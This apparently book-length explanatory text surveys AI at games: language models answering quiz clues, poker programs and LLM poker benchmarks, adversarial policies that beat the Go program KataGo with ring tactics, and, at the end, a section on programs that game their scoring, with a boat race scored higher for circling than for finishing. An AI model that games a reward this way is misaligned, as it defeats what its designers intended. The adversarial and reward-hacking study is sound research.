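| Claude Opus 4.8, random sample | 300 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, clues broadcast after its training | 300 | 95% |

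The later clues test whether the models had memorised old ones, which are widely available online. Qwen's two-point drop is too large to be chance, though clues from different years may differ in difficulty. Claude's one-point drop is smaller than the standard error. Both drops are small, so neither model depends much on having seen the clue before. The models may still have memorised the relevant facts, since a clue written in 2025 may ask about ancient Rome, but recalling facts is much of what the quiz is meant to test.

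Watson won its practice games on episodes that had not been broadcast, so Noever and McKee go too far when they write that its design would make it score zero on clues from after it was built. It would have failed on clues about later events, but so would a language model without access to newer information.

Wordplay and final clues are still difficult for a system of the smaller model's size. The model got 88% of science clues and 87% of clues about places right, but only 58% of those involving wordplay, such as anagrams and rhymes. The dollar value of a clue made little difference. It got 48% of final clues right, compared with roughly half for average human contestants and about two thirds for the best human champions. Noever and McKee conclude that language models have largely solved the problem of working out what an awkwardly worded clue means, which took up much of IBM's effort.

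These scores come from lists of clues, however, and the models had to answer every one, with no opponents, buzzer or bets. Speed might not be an obstacle, since Qwen took a median of 0.83 seconds per clue.

A language model in a real contest would still need a rule for when to answer. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes one for the quiz competition QANTA, where a wrong answer loses half as many points as a right one earns. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected value of buzzing is *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. But the system buzzes only when the model's stated confidence is at least 90%, to leave a margin of safety. This margin is much wider than the one in Watson's rule, and it gives up points whenever the stated confidence is accurate and waiting brings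 no new information.

On *Jeopardy!*, choosing whether to answer a clue would matter less for a model as accurate as Claude than it did for Watson. If Claude answered every clue and got 95% right, it would gain 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 of each clue's value on average. Watson, at 75.4%, would have gained about 0.51, so it had much more to gain from staying silent when unsure.

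## Poker: specialised programs and language models

Watson's bets on *Jeopardy!* depended on its chance of being right, and its opponents could learn little from them. In poker, every bet gives the other players some evidence about the bettor's cards. A player who bets only with good cards is easy to play against, because opponents can fold to every bet.

A poker program has to bluff at the right rate. Between 2015 and 2019, specialised programs essentially solved one form of poker and beat professionals at two others. General language models play much worse than those programs, but they were not designed for poker.

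### Why a good player has to bluff

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a form of poker small enough to work through by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. The first player may check (bet nothing) or bet one chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. Anyone facing a bet must either call, by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

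Suppose the first player always checks, which is one of several equally good ways to open. The second player should bet with a king, since a king can't lose. Betting with a queen is a mistake, because a jack will fold and a king will call. A jack can't win if the cards are compared, so a player holding one must either check and lose one chip or bluff.

The table shows the first player's average result in chips for each deal. The first player always calls with a king and folds a jack, and when holding a queen, responds to the second player's bluffing.

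| First player's card | Second player's card | Jacks never bluff; queens fold | Jacks bluff and queens call a third of the time | Jacks always bluff; queens call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +2/3 | +2 |
| Queen | King | −1 | −4/3 | −2 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +4/3 | +2 |
| King | Queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | −1/18 | +1/6 |

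A second player who never bluffs gives up an advantage of 1/18 of a chip per hand, and one who always bluffs loses money. The right rate is the one that leaves the first player unable to gain by changing how often a queen calls. If the second player bets every king and a fraction *b* of jacks, calling with a queen wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, for an average of

(2*b* − 2) / (1 + *b*).

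Folding loses one chip, and calling loses the same on average when *b* is one third. By a similar calculation, a player holding a queen should call a third of the time, and the two strategies together form a Nash equilibrium.

At equilibrium, a player holding a jack loses one chip on average whether they bluff or check. Bluffing instead raises the profit from kings, because an opponent who holds a queen and has to worry about bluffs will sometimes call a bet made with a king. This is also why the choice to bluff has to be random. *CFR and Poker* points out that a single fixed move in each position can be optimal in chess or Go, while good poker requires mixing actions with the right probabilities.

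### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most of the strong poker programs found their mixtures of moves with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) begins with a single round of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. A player throws rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have tied and scored 0, so the regret for not playing it is 1. Scissors would have won and scored 1, so its regret is 2. Under regret matching, the player picks the next move with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets, so paper has probability 1/3 and scissors 2/3.

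Suppose the player then throws scissors and loses to rock. The regrets from this round are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. Adding them to the earlier ones gives totals of 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next mix is one sixth rock, one half paper and one third scissors.

An opponent who knew this rule could calculate each mix in advance and exploit it. A program avoids this by training in private, using the rule for both sides. The mix fluctuates from round to round, but in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side's average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

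CFR applies regret matching separately to every situation a player can face, as defined only by what that player can see. Kuhn poker has 12 such situations. If both players start by choosing at random, and the first player checks with a queen and then faces a bet, the opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king. Calling therefore has an average payoff of 0, while folding has a payoff of −1. Choosing between them at random averages −0.5, which is 0.5 less than calling, so the regret for calling is 0.5.

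The program then weights that regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would produce the situation if the player were trying to reach it. The regret is called counterfactual because of this "if". The first player gets the queen in a third of deals and the opponent bets half the time, so the weight is 1/6 and the weighted regret is 1/12. Calling is the only action with positive regret, so on the next pass the first player always calls with a queen. When the first player calls too often with a queen, the second player loses money by bluffing with a jack, and the second player's regret for not checking the jack grows. Over many passes, the second player's average rate of bluffing with a jack approaches one third.

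### Cepheus and a lifetime of hands

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. Each hand has up to four rounds of betting. The "limit" version fixes the size of each bet, while "no-limit" lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start each hand, and players usually quote results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

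Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em in January 2015. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) count 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> situations in which a player must decide, or 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> after merging those that differ only in the names of the suits. They ran a faster version of the CFR algorithm on 200 computers for 68.5 days. The run made 1,579 passes through the whole game and used about 11 terabytes of disk space.

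The resulting strategy has an exploitability of just under 0.1 bb/100. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to tell this from zero. They take a lifetime to be 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds, so the standard error over that lifetime is 5/√61,000,000 big blinds a hand, or 0.064 bb/100. Even an opponent who played the best response throughout would have a one in 20 chance of finishing behind.

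Cepheus was also useful for measuring older programs. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier Alberta program, lost 1.9 bb/100 to Cepheus, less than the 2008 version did, but its exploitability was higher, at 44 bb/100 compared with 27. A program can therefore do well against an equilibrium player and still have a large weakness, because an equilibrium player doesn't adjust its play to exploit weaknesses.

Over about two years, visitors to the Alberta website played 3.6 million hands against Cepheus and lost 17 bb/100. To see how Cepheus did against the better players, Bowling's group ranked frequent players on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, because many of the highest scorers on any one set of hands would have been lucky. The top fifth still lost 8.7 bb/100.

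### No-limit poker, with two players and with six

A computer can't store a strategy for every situation in no-limit hold'em, because the game has more than 10<sup>164</sup> possible states. Programs have to simplify the game or calculate part of their strategy during play.

Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico played four professionals in 2015 and lost $732,713 in virtual money over 80,000 hands, according to The Robot Report. With a big blind of $100, that is a loss of 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, called the result a statistical tie. That is defensible as a claim about significance, because two-player no-limit results vary so much that the loss was probably less than two standard errors. But three of the four professionals finished ahead, most likely because they were better players than Claudico.

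DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, played 33 professionals in late 2016. At each decision it worked out a new strategy for the next part of the hand, using a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. Libratus, Claudico's successor, used CFR to prepare a rough strategy for a simplified game, then recalculated the later betting rounds in more detail during play. Overnight, it improved its responses to bet sizes its opponents had used. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours of computing (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

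Fortune (2017) reported that bookmakers favoured the humans by 4 or 5 to 1 before the Libratus match. The four professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, specialised in the two-player game. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days and lost about $1.77 million in chips.

Pluribus, which Sandholm and Noam Brown developed with Facebook, played six-player poker in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average, so the only evidence of Pluribus's strength is its results.

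| Program | Form of hold'em | Opponents | Hands | Winnings (bb/100) | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Two-player limit | Website visitors | 3,564,094 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 48.6 | 2 |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | 4 professionals | 120,000 | 14.7 | 4 |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

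The programs can't be ranked by their winnings, because they played different games against different opponents. DeepStack's large margin partly reflects weaker opposition, and only 11 of its 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. Pluribus's win has the weakest statistical support, at just under two standard errors above zero. In a second test, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won 3.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.5.

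These programs could only play poker, and none could explain a bluff in words. Cepheus had no strategy for bets of varying size, and DeepStack and Libratus were built for two players. Their methods were more widely useful. Bowling and colleagues report that researchers have used CFR algorithms for decisions under uncertainty with no opponent, with medical treatment as a possible application. ReBeL, a later Facebook program, needed much less built-in knowledge of poker, and its makers released a version for Liar's Dice, according to NVIDIA's *Facebook's AI Model Outmatches Competitors in Poker*. Someone still has to supply the rules and run the training again for each new game.

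### Taking luck out of the results

The simplest correction for luck is to deal every hand twice. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine* describes a 2007 match in which two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami, played an earlier program called Polaris at separate tables. Polaris played Eslami with the cards Laak had been dealt, and Eslami held the cards Polaris had against Laak. Adding the two results cancels most of the luck of the deal. The humans finished $395 ahead over 1,995 duplicated hands in a $10–$20 game, or about 1 bb/100. The Libratus match also used mirrored hands.

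Duplicate dealing can't remove all the luck, since a player may bluff when the opponent happens to have a strong hand. A method called AIVAT removes more of it by subtracting an estimate of how lucky each new card was, as the luck analysis used in backgammon does for each roll. If a program's strategy is known, AIVAT makes the same correction for the program's random choices, such as whether to call or fold. It can also average over all the hands the program might have held, given how it played, instead of counting only the one it was dealt.

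These corrections average zero over many hands, so poor estimates make AIVAT remove less luck but don't bias the result towards either side. AIVAT changed DeepStack's measured win rate only slightly, from 49.2 to 48.6 bb/100, but reduced the standard error from about 11 to about 2. Provost and colleagues say that it typically cuts the standard error to about a third, a reduction that would otherwise take roughly ten times as many hands.

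### Nine language models at one table

In October 2025 the developer Max Pavlov ran PokerBattle.ai, a no-limit hold'em game between nine language models. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* lists them as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Magistral and GLM 4.6. Each started with $100,000 in play money, and the blinds were $10 and $20.

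After 3,799 hands, o3 had won $36,691, Claude $33,641 and Grok $28,796, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. Llama 4 had lost its entire $100,000. In big blinds, o3 won 1,835, or 48 per 100 hands. It led Claude by $3,050, or about 153 big blinds, a difference of 4 per 100 hands.

Whether luck could explain that lead depends on how much results vary from hand to hand. Provost and colleagues later tested 15 language-model set-ups in two-player games of 5,000 hands and published both the chips won and the AIVAT scores. The two measures differ by about 25 big blinds per 100 hands on a typical run, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 big blinds per hand. Over 3,799 hands, the standard error of one player's total would then be 18 × √3,799, or about 1,100 big blinds ($22,000). For the difference between two players, it would be about 1,550 big blinds.

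o3's lead over Claude was only a tenth of a standard error, too small to establish which model was better. o3's profit was about 1.7 standard errors above zero, which is also unremarkable, since the luckiest of nine equally skilled players would finish about 1.5 standard errors ahead on average.

This estimate is rough because players fold more often at a table of nine, which reduces the variation, while stacks of 5,000 big blinds allow much larger pots than the 200-big-blind stacks in the two-player tests. If the true variation was half as large, o3's overall profit would be hard to explain by luck, but its lead over Claude would still be only a fifth of a standard error. Even on the first estimate, Llama's loss of 5,000 big blinds is more than four standard errors, which shows that it played badly.

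A language model can beat other language models at poker without playing well. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* notes that many of the models struggled with bluffing, the odds of calling a bet, and the advantage of acting last. The statistician and poker player Nate Silver had asked o3 to deal and narrate a hand between eight players. "It got pretty much everything wrong", he wrote in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, though narrating a whole table is a different task from playing one hand.

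Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) did more to control luck. It ran 17 models through 20,000 hands, in 100-hand games at tables of ten. For its first ten models, it used ten fixed sets of shuffles and replayed each with ten different seatings. A model that finished first in one seating went out early in another with the same shuffles. GPT-5.2 ranked first, but no model or style of play dominated. Gemini 3 Flash played cautiously and came third, at a tenth of GPT-5.2's cost.

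### Kaggle Game Arena

In 2025, Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle launched Game Arena, a platform where language models play one another. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a poker competition for 2–4 February 2026. The eight highest-ranked models would play two-player no-limit hold'em in a knockout, alongside a separate leaderboard. The leaderboard is the better measure of skill, because one lucky match can decide a knockout. Neither can show how well the models play compared with humans, since they play only one another.

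Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led the platform's tables for chess and for Werewolf, a game of conversation in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves. In the first chess rankings, o3 had an estimated human rating of 1686, according to Chessdom (2025), which is about club standard. The specialised chess program Stockfish rates above 3700. The Werewolf ranking calls for some caution because *MINDGAMES* (2026) found that high places in a similar game, Secret Mafia, partly reflected surviving other players' illegal moves and technical errors.

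### Language models against a superhuman program

A much better test is to play every model against the same strong opponent. The poker training company GTO Wizard has a program that calculates near-equilibrium strategies during play. It beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues had each language model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against this program. The models were given a text description of the hand so far and had no calculator or other tools.

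| Player | Chips won (bb/100) | Luck-adjusted score (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

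Without the luck correction, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared to beat a superhuman program. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 bb/100 in chips. Averaging over the hands its opponent might have held reduces this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for lucky choices by the opponent leaves a loss of 17.8 bb/100.

Language models progressed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 in less than three years. GPT-4 lost twice as much as it would have by folding every hand, and once described a board with three fives as five of a kind. GPT-5.3 still misread its own cards about 2% of the time, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit.

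The models also bluffed badly. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold to those raises, just as a player holding a queen in Kuhn poker can fold to somebody who never bluffs with a jack. Provost and colleagues observe that the models seem to treat each hand in isolation and rarely vary how they play it.

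GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it made no adjustments to exploit this habit. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore measures only moves that lose money against equilibrium play. A player loses nothing against such a program by choosing an action that belongs in the equilibrium mix, however predictably they choose it.

### Adding expert rules

Li and colleagues tried to improve the models with a better harness, the software that feeds a language model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In their system, PokerSkill, ordinary code first works out facts such as the type of hand, the pattern of betting and the pressure from the opponent's bets. It then gives the model only the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, which covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The code also rules out unsuitable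 actions, and the model chooses from the rest.

| Model | Without the rules (bb/100) | With the rules (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |

If the margins are standard errors, the gains for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are each a little over two standard errors. The gain for Opus 4.7 is only about 1.2, so it could be luck.

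Li and colleagues think that the models have already learned enough poker theory and mainly fail to pick the principle that matters in a given hand. As an example of a serious error, they cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but reasoned as if it held a king and a queen. Their results fit this explanation, but also the simpler one that the experts' library supplies knowledge the models lack. The library includes tables of how often to raise each starting hand, which game-theory programs originally computed. PokerSkill therefore uses these programs' results, although it doesn't run such a program during play.

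No general language model had beaten GTO Wizard's program by June 2026, when the company's *AI Poker Leaderboard* carried the line "Every major LLM benchmarked. None have won." The tested models date from May 2026 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since.

Matches against professionals would help only if they included enough hands and set clear limits on outside assistance. dev.fun (2026) announced a contest whose best AI agents would meet the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates. Some entrants could consult equilibrium-solving programs, so a win wouldn't show that the language model itself could play. A language model could also write a program to play poker, as Gemini did for rock-paper-scissors. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues ran a tournament of such programs, and those written by Claude 4 Sonnet did best.

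### Strong narrow play and weaker general play

GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 looks less bad beside some earlier results. Slumbot lost slightly more to the same opponent, though the difference is within the margin of error. Four leading professionals lost 14.7 bb/100 to Libratus, but this comparison is much looser because they faced a different program.

Neither comparison shows that GPT-5.3 would do well against an opponent who studied it. Hyperborean 2009 lost little to Cepheus despite being highly exploitable, and a model that re-raises only its best hands may also be highly exploitable. Professionals adapt to their opponents, so they might win far more from GPT-5.3 than GTO Wizard's program did, but nobody has measured this.

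Libratus's win is good evidence that a machine can handle hidden information and bluffing at the highest level in one game, after enormous computation devoted to it. The win gives little reason to expect competence at anything else. The language models, which received the game as text, played only passably, but their results support a broader claim about ability because models of the same kind also play chess and answer quiz clues.

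The language models' training text included strategy books, forum discussions and the output of equilibrium-solving programs, so part of their skill at poker came indirectly from the specialised programs that still beat them.

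## Go: superhuman programs with a weakness that amateurs can use

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The best Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat one of these programs in 97% of games, even though the opponent loses to novices. A strong amateur then learned to beat the program the same way, without a computer's help.

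### How AlphaGo and KataGo choose a move

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors combine neural networks with tree search. For any position, the networks estimate the chance of winning and give each legal move a probability of being the one to play. The search then examines continuations one position at a time. From the current board, it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + α*p*√*N* / (1 + *n*),

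and repeats this at each later position until it reaches one it hasn't examined. *Q* is the average estimate in the positions already examined after that move, and *p* is the network's probability for the move. The search has tried this move *n* times, and all the moves from the same position *N* times. The constant α sets how readily it tries neglected moves. On the opponent's turns, it subtracts the second term and follows the lowest value.

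Suppose α is 1 and the search has tried two moves 100 times in all. The first has an average of 0.60, a probability of 0.7 and 90 tries, so its value is 0.60 + 0.7 × 10/91, or about 0.68. The second has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.2 and 10 tries, so its value is about 0.73, and the search tries it next. A move with a probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of at most 0.01, so the search might never try it, even if it were the best move. At the end, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

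AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, by four games to one in 2016. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* credits the match with helping to start the current enthusiasm for AI. The match alone was modest evidence for the common conclusion that machines had overtaken humans at Go, since a program exactly as good as Lee would have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time. Later results were much clearer. ELF OpenGo, a program from 2019, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

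KataGo is stronger still. David Wu published it in 2019 as a free, open-source program, and many professionals use it to analyse their games. It learns by playing against itself, training its network to predict which moves its search will choose and who will win. Its strength depends on how many positions, called "visits", it adds to its search for each move. By comparing programs with one another, Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 version played like a weak professional when it didn't search and better than any human above 128 visits. At 512 visits, its rating was more than 600 points above the top human's, which means the human would win about 2% of games.

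### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues' attacker also combines a neural network with tree search, but it trained against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new network would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers first trained the attacker against an early version of KataGo. As it started to win, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

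The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed when its network estimated that it was about 135 points ahead. But under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained on, the attacker's stray stones cancelled much of KataGo's territory, and KataGo lost by 86 points on average. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost every game. They then trained a second attacker against the modified program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second attacker found a different weakness, which the unmodified program also has.

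The second attacker is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ended up with a novice's rank. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker was at a slight disadvantage against people because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's.

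### The ring, step by step

An expert on the team analysed a game in which the attacker played White against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began a small square group that looked dead, meaning that KataGo could capture it whatever the attacker did. KataGo's stones surrounded it.

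From move 74, the attacker, playing White, gradually surrounded the black stones that enclosed one of its groups. These black stones had joined into a ring, with white stones inside and outside, so White could take away the ring's liberties from both sides. Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo didn't play one, and after move 189 it had lost both the ring and the game.

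In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the usual human defence is to capture the inner group first, which is easy because it has few liberties.

Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts the ring's liberties more than once. If the network adds each stone's liberties to a running total that passes from stone to stone, the total would stop growing at the end of a line but keep growing around a ring, because it returns to stones already counted. A ring about to run out of liberties would then appear to have plenty.

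There is good evidence that the closed loop causes the weakness, though this is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues changed one stone in a position to break the ring, without changing which side was winning, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Tseng and colleagues did the same with their own program on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning in both positions, but the program put White's chance of winning at 80% with the ring closed and 2% with it broken.

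### How far more search helps

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move. The last two rates have standard errors of five or six percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so searching more is not a practical defence.

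More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games against an early version of the attacker, in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The final version of the attacker set traps that took longer to close, so KataGo had to look further ahead to detect them. In five positions from games that this version won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion.

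### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice. He studied the attacker's games and then copied its strategy without computer help. He built a small group for KataGo to surround, surrounded KataGo's ring of stones in turn, and secured the capture before KataGo defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

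*Human games*, a page on the project's website, gives his results. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

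The attacking program did much worse against opponents it hadn't trained on, winning 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo. Its search predicted the replies KataGo would make, but these opponents often played differently. Pelrine had learned the general plan and could adapt it to each opponent. His success shows that the attack doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves or a quirk of one program.

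### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu set a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first fewer than one in a thousand, to start from positions containing rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this defence and two others worked against new attackers.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it loses track of a large loop. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals.

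| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
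| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small inner group | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring among capturable stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring near the centre | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All of the defences failed, though some made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. This defence also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker's computation in the last row looks high because it includes the original training against KataGo. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer program.

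*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR AI, describes the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, planning to recapture, but this would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the extra time to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

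Pelrine could copy the gift attack only when KataGo wasn't searching. The larger-ring attack was easier to copy, and on his third attempt he used it to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues observe that the different rings look similar to people and are about equally easy to defend against. But training the programs on one kind gave them little protection against the next. The researchers suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or replacing ordinary self-play with methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium.

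Mixing the two network designs also gives only partial protection. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a mixed network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so their win rates don't show whether the 2025 and 2026 versions have the same weakness.

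### Does KataGo lack a concept that beginners have?

Beginners learn early to count a group's liberties, and they count each one once whether the group is a line or a ring. KataGo seems to have learned a method that gives the right count for nearly every group in normal play but fails on rings. This would explain why a one-stone change can reverse its evaluation and why training on one ring doesn't prepare it for another. Vice concluded that Go programs are "not as sophisticated as we were led to think".

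That conclusion is fair about this one judgement but misleading about KataGo's play in general, which is still far better than any professional's in ordinary games. People have blind spots too, and nobody has searched for them this thoroughly. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, and it played about a million training games against opponents that didn't learn from their losses. A professional would get tired, notice the pattern and change strategy. If researchers could attack a human champion in the same way, without the champion adapting, they might well find an equally embarrassing weakness.

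Access to the network matters less once somebody knows the plan. Pelrine had no such access to the program he beat on KGS, and he won nearly every game in the same way. A person who had lost a few games like this would start to protect the ring, but KataGo can learn to do so only through further training.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that does not require comparing human and machine blind spots directly. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, since an amateur could stop these attacks virtually every time. The standard is one-sided, because KataGo could also take over from a champion at many points and do better. But it is a sensible test for anyone planning to replace a person with a machine, since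 it identifies failures the person would have avoided.

### What a record against people leaves unmeasured

A program's record against people measures how well it plays in the positions that people usually create. Large rings are rare in normal games. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

Playing more games of the same kind would have done little to reveal the weakness, because those games don't show how a program would do against an opponent who plays differently. A single rating for each player also can't represent a novice-level program that beats KataGo.

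A program's worst-case strength can fall while its average strength rises. Tseng and colleagues followed two of their programs through training, and both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they became stronger. An early version of KataGo also resisted the fully trained attacker better than later versions did. The team's expert suggests that this version, like many human beginners, made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group under attack.

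*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested programs of the same general type on Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for a computer to look up the perfect move. The programs' strong overall results obscured persistent mistakes that gave up winning positions. Training on perfect play greatly reduced these mistakes, but nobody has worked out perfect play for full-sized Go.

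## Programs that raise the score without playing as intended

The first program that Wang and colleagues trained to attack KataGo won because KataGo passed too early under the computer scoring rules. Few Go players would call this way of winning good play. A loophole win is a high score that a program gets in a way the rules or scoring allowed but the designers did not intend. Such wins can happen because a learning program changes its behaviour in whatever way raises its score, and the score only stands in for what the designers want.

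### A race in which circling pays

Suppose a boat race lasts up to 300 seconds. The course takes 100 seconds and passes 20 targets worth 10 points each. Crossing the finish line earns 500 points and ends the race. A lagoon beside the start has three more 10-point targets, which reappear every five seconds, just as the boat completes a circle.

| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | 200 + 500 = 700 |
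| Circle for 300 seconds | 60 × 30 = 1,800 |
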